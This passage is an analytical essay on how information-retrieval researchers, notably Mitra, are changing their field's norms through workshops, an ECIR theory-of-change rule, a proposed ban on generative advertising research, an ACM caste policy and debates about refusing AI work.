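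Researchers could run a cheap trial with the Open Web Index, whose licence permits research. A community that speaks a minority language could take the pages in that language, about 100 megabytes of text in the earlier example, and decide with a few engineers how to rank, label and remove them. The engineers would then hand over the system and leave. If members were still changing it two years later, and finding things there that Google did not show them, Mitra would have practical evidence for his programme. If it stopped working within months, that would suggest that permission to change a system matters less than paying someone to maintain it.

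## Conference rules, red lines and refusal among search researchers

Nobody has yet built a search platform using Freirean design, but some search researchers have begun to change the rules of their own field. Mitra doubts that researchers can transform search technology without first transforming their own community. The measures so far vary widely in whom they bind.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Effect reported by December 2026 |
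|---|---|---|
| Report on values from a 2025 strategy workshop (SWIRL) | Nobody | It led to the JEDI workshops |
| Theory of change at the 2026 European search conference (ECIR) | Authors who chose one track and proposed something new | 19 accepted papers, with no follow-up on what they achieved |
| JEDI workshops, July and November 2026 | People attending | No published manifesto |
| Ban on research into generative advertising | Nobody, since it is only a proposal | None |
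| Caste in the harassment policy of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) | People taking part in ACM activities | The rule changed |
| Open letter and paper on AI in universities, 2025 | Nobody | A public argument |

### One discussion group in seven

The Strategic Workshop on Information Retrieval in Lorne (SWIRL) brings researchers together every few years to discuss where the field should go. Before the fourth meeting, in February 2025, the organisers asked invitees what should be on the agenda. Trippas and colleagues report that 19 answers mentioned generative AI and RAG, while nine mentioned ethics, fairness and social responsibility. Participants later voted on topics and split into seven groups. One group, which included Mitra, discussed "societal, democratic, and emancipatory values", and the other six discussed efficiency, generative models, new ways of interacting with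 information, AI agents, simulated users and evaluation.

The values group asked colleagues to state the values behind their work, debate them openly, and find ways to account for them when building and testing systems. It suggested adding questions about values to peer review and studying calls for papers to see what the field rewards. It also wanted researchers to examine the social effects of two common aims, developing artificial general intelligence and making money. The group did not choose values for the field or propose any bans. Its members described research guided by democratic theory as still "peripheral", and Mitra later wrote that a consensus was emerging among only "a subset" of researchers.

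The group acknowledged that researchers who follow its proposals and keep to explicit values may have fewer technical solutions to choose from, build less effective systems, and find it harder to publish in prestigious venues. Companies with other values might also stop sharing data and offering internships, which would hurt a field that gets most of its large data sets from companies.

A workshop can influence what people study even if it has no power. The 2018 SWIRL meeting named fairness, accountability, confidentiality and transparency as a research direction, and a large literature followed. But Mitra finds little evidence that the dominant search platforms have applied the fairness research in ways that serve social justice. The 2025 report could likewise lead to many papers about values and few changes to search engines.

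### A theory of change for new tools

The European Conference on Information Retrieval (ECIR) has had a track called IR-for-Good since 2024. In 2026 its chairs, Mitra and Maria Heuss, moved it into the main programme and gave it a new rule. In the call for papers, ECIR required anyone who proposed a new tool, method, dataset or intervention to include a section on their theory of change. The chairs recommended that it answer three questions:

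1. What social need does the work address, and how will the work help?
2. What has to be true for it to have that effect, and how likely is that?
3. What harm might it do, including new kinds of harm?

Position papers and critiques were exempt, since they should make such an argument anyway. The section counted towards the 12-page limit.

One of the chairs' examples applies the Jevons paradox to a paper whose stated environmental benefit comes from making a resource-intensive search model more efficient. Suppose a company runs the model on 10 million queries a day at one watt-hour each, and the new method cuts the energy per query by 60%. Daily use falls from 10 megawatt-hours to 4. If the more efficient model then attracts more queries, the saving disappears at 25 million a day, because 25 million × 0.4 watt-hours is 10 megawatt-hours. In general, if the new method uses a fraction r of the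 old energy per query, total use falls only if the number of queries grows by a factor of less than 1/r.

Growth by a factor of 2.5 doesn't require people to search more. The company may have been running the model on only a tenth of its searches because of the cost. If the company responds to greater efficiency by using the model for all 100 million, daily use rises to 40 megawatt-hours, minus the energy the older, cheaper method used. The chairs asked authors to consider how likely such growth is.

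An honest author could easily answer the first question and give the threshold of 2.5 for the second, but could not say how likely the company is to stay below it, because only the company knows its plans. Answering is still somewhat useful, because it turns "our method helps the environment" into a claim with a condition that somebody could later check. The third question is a little one-sided, since it covers unintended harms but not unintended benefits. SWIRL's efficiency group pointed out one such benefit, that cheaper systems help to prevent a monopoly by the few organisations that can afford expensive models.

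Anand, Urbano and colleagues (2026) write in *Report on the 48th European Conference on Information Retrieval (ECIR 2026)* that the track accepted 19 of 56 submissions, or 33.9%. (They also give a rate of 34.5%, which would fit 55 submissions.) The main programme accepted 23% of full papers. The track's best-paper award went to the comparison of nine language models that found DeepSeek consistently supporting the Chinese government.

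It is less clear how strictly reviewers applied the rule. The call uses the word "require", but Anand and colleagues, who include both chairs, later wrote that they "encouraged" authors to add the section. They don't report how many papers included one or whether reviewers rejected any paper for a weak one. The track also received only about one in seven of the research papers submitted to ECIR, and authors who disliked the rule could submit to another track. The chairs hope to pass on to the whole field the practices that work. A first step would be to check in a few years whether the conditions set out in the 19 papers came true.

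### Two workshops and an unpublished manifesto

The discussions at SWIRL prompted Mitra, Dana Mckay and Michael Ekstrand to organise the workshop on Justice, Emancipation, Democracy, and Information Access (JEDI) with Sanne Vrijenhoek and Maria Murray. SIGIR, the field's main conference, hosted it in Melbourne in July 2026. The organisers planned to identify risks to people's access to information in the morning and research projects in the afternoon, then spend an hour drafting a manifesto of definitions, principles and practices for the rest of the field.

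For the workshop at ASIS&T on 6 November, Mitra and colleagues planned a vote on ideas and another hour to write a manifesto. As of early December, neither workshop appears to have published one. The second had taken place only a month before, but the first had taken place more than four months before. The organisers may simply have wanted information scientists to help write it, since the second workshop was meant to bring them together with search specialists.

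The rule at SIGIR against debating whether any group "deserves or should expect justice and emancipation" did bind people, at least for a day. There is a good case for it. A researcher from a persecuted caste should not have to spend a workshop on justice arguing that her caste deserves it. Workshops often limit their subject, and nobody has to attend.

The words "should expect" could exclude someone who holds that society owes equal rights to every individual and nothing further to groups. This person does not think that any group is inferior, but arguably denies that a group as such should expect emancipation. Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka would object to the exclusion because they think that letting one conception of justice dominate sets aside considerations central to other well-argued conceptions. A rule against denying anybody's equal standing would protect the same people and still allow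 this argument.

The rule also affects what a manifesto could be used for. A movement can reasonably write its manifesto with people who already share its aims, but a ban on some kind of research needs the agreement of the whole field, including researchers who would not have felt welcome when the manifesto was written.

### Red lines and refusal

Mitra wants search researchers to agree on red lines, kinds of research that nobody in the field should do. Belkin and Robertson made a similar appeal in 1976, urging researchers to settle their limits before conflicting demands arrive. Mitra's example is research on generative advertising and on related technologies "whose core objective is to manipulate public opinion at scale". In generative advertising, a model writes the advertisement or works a sponsor's message into its answer. Someone who asks a chatbot for a good travel laptop might get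 a friendly paragraph that favours the sponsor's laptop but doesn't look like an advertisement.

As worded, the ban might stop some of the research that would protect people. *Advertising in AI systems* (2025) lists open problems such as how to enforce disclosure rules for sponsored text within an answer, how to let people opt out, and how to measure a model's commercial bias. Work on any of these is research on generative advertising. A ban on building or improving generative advertisements, with an exception for detecting and measuring them, would fit Mitra's purpose better. Some cases would remain borderline because a company could use a good detector to write advertisements that escape it.

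No search conference appears to have adopted the ban, and research on the subject continues. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) came out a month before Mitra's article, so it does not show that anyone defied him. It cites an October 2024 post in which Microsoft's advertising business promoted generative AI to advertisers. Reviewers at a conference that adopted the ban would have to judge each paper's purpose, and companies could continue the work without publishing it.

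The clearest success so far is on a much narrower matter. In *ACM and Caste*, Mitra (2026) describes noticing that the ACM, the professional body that SIGIR belongs to, prohibited harassment over race, religion, gender and disability but did not mention caste. He raised this with Vanessa Murdock, then chair of SIGIR's executive committee, who took it to the ACM. By April 2026 the ACM had added caste to its harassment policy and its diversity statement. ECIR's IR-for-Good track also expects authors to follow the policy. The policy is binding, but it governs how people treat one another, not what they may study. Changing it took a request to an officer of the organisation instead of a movement. The request probably succeeded because the ACM already had a rule and people to enforce it, and only had to add caste. A ban on a research topic would need a new rule and someone willing to enforce it.

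Researchers can refuse individual projects without a general ban. Mitra lists refusal among the methods of his critical frame, along with repairing harm and building rival technologies, and cites *When Not to Design, Build, or Deploy* (Barocas and colleagues, 2020). Treating refusal as a method means that a project can end with a decision not to build. For example, a team that wants to make search results fairer to women might need to infer each user's gender. Fairness researchers would ordinarily look for the most accurate way to do this. A team that allows for refusal might conclude that a database of everyone's gender is more dangerous than the unfairness, abandon the system, and publish its reasons. The IR-for-Good track would be a suitable place to publish them, since it invites critiques of existing methods.

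### The argument in universities

The call for refusal goes well beyond search. On 27 June 2025 Dutch academics addressed an *Open Letter* (2025) to their universities, saying that they could not condone the uncritical use of AI by students, staff or managers. They also asked the universities to reconsider direct financial relationships with AI companies. In September, Guest, Suarez and colleagues (2025), in *Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia*, set out the argument at length:

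1. Societies took up tobacco, combustion engines and social media without enough scrutiny, and scientists now regret having helped or stood by.
2. AI is arriving in universities in the same way, without the consent of the people who work and study there.
3. Vague terms such as "generative AI" make it harder to discuss what the products do.
4. A university's own values, such as openness and critical reflection, should limit its use of AI.
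5. Universities should therefore rethink their position.

The announcement of a seminar at Universiteit Leiden in February 2026 gives software that adds a chatbot in a routine update as an example of the second step. In search research, the obvious sign of uncritical adoption is that nobody checked whether the model does the job. Guest and colleagues use "uncritical" differently, so that a university that tested a chatbot thoroughly and then imposed it on everyone would still have adopted it uncritically. That is a fair complaint about office software, but it applies less to a laboratory that chooses to use a language model as a judge, though it might apply to students who have to use the laboratory's methods.

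The comparison with tobacco shows that institutions can be slow to recognise harm, but it can't show that AI is harmful. In the version published in *Digital Culture and Education*, Guest and colleagues put more weight on companies' conduct, comparing the rhetoric of AI firms with that of the tobacco and petroleum industries. Radboud University published a statement by one of the researchers that AI "is not able to produce actual, qualitative academic work", but models now prove research-level theorems, so that part of the case has already failed.

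The most direct reply is Replication Index's *Against the “Against”* (2025), a blog post that its author wrote with the help of ChatGPT. It accuses Guest and colleagues of treating all use of AI as uncritical, although people can use AI carefully, just as they can read journal articles carefully. This is a serious objection, since a policy needs some way to distinguish careful use from uncritical use. Downes (2025), who writes about online learning, argues that Guest and colleagues should defend university values such as openness and diversity in their own right, and that attacking AI instead helps the opponents of those values. Willighagen (2025) wanted to sign the open letter but repeatedly got stuck on its first paragraphs.

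### How Mitra left Microsoft

Mitra's departure from the technology industry is often the first example of refusal that comes up in this debate, partly because he mentions it in his papers and talks. In a July 2025 post, *Why I am leaving big tech*, he wrote that he had learned the month before that he was being laid off, although the brief accounts in his papers and talks can give the impression that he resigned. He had thought about leaving for several years, and the news prompted him to decide not to look for another job at a large technology company. His reasons included the war in Gaza and the hype around AI.

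The decision was a real refusal, since a search researcher with his record could probably have found another industry job. Companies across the industry were cutting tens of thousands of jobs at the time, so the layoff is not evidence that Microsoft wanted to silence him.

He also described how companies limit their own research on ethics. Employees may study fairness and harmful stereotypes as long as the work makes the company look responsible. They may not study military uses of AI or criticise the company, especially when its profits are at stake. Any wrongdoers in their studies must be outsiders. In his 2026 article he adds that large companies edit such research to keep it from focusing on their own power.

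Mitra's account deserves attention because he used to work at Microsoft, but he gives no example of a paper that a company changed or blocked. He published criticism of the industry while he worked there, which does not contradict his account, because he says that the forbidden subject is one's own employer.

Microsoft does not appear to have answered Mitra publicly. Its closest public statement dates from 2023 and concerns a different decision. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* revealed that the company had dismissed the whole ethics and society team in its AI organisation, as part of 10,000 job cuts. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules. According to Fortune's *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* (2023), Microsoft praised the team's "trailblazing work" and said its product teams now had people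 responsible for applying the principles. The layoffs fit Mitra's claim that critics inside companies are losing influence, but do not show whether companies censor papers. Conferences could collect better evidence by asking authors who work for companies whether their employer reviewed the paper and required any changes.

### Does refusal leave the work to companies?

One objection to refusal is that if careful researchers won't work on a technology, companies will build it without them and build it worse. Trippas and colleagues list this among the risks for the field. They warn that if researchers and companies don't work together, researchers will miss what companies learn about users and the public may get poor systems. They point to the way chatbots have settled on one standard interface.

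Mitra answers that researchers cannot make companies use their work, so they give up little influence by refusing. His career partly supports this. He was one of the researchers who described how Bing used language models as judges, so company researchers' work can reach a product. But Bing wanted cheaper and more accurate labels, and he sees little sign that the big platforms want fair ranking.

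The objection is much stronger for auditing and for building public alternatives than for generative advertising. Advertising companies already have the data, engineers and money to develop generative advertisements, so a university group that declines to help them probably makes the advertisements no worse for the public. But companies have little reason to publish their own failures. Outsiders measured how often Google's AI Overviews misreport their sources, and an outsider found that xAI had not published all of Grok's instructions. Researchers who refused to touch generative AI at all would leave such audits undone. They would also make it harder to build a public alternative, since many people now expect a search engine to answer questions.

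One person's refusal also achieves little if a colleague takes the grant, and refusing is far harder for some people than others. Mitra acknowledged that he could make his decision because he had permanent residence in Canada and enough savings for a while. A doctoral student on a temporary visa, whose supervisor depends on company money, is in a much weaker position. This is the best argument for agreeing on a red line, even if companies ignore it, rather than relying on individual refusal. If no conference in the field would publish work on more persuasive advertisements, the student could turn the project down on the grounds that it would not lead to a publication, without having to criticise the supervisor's politics.
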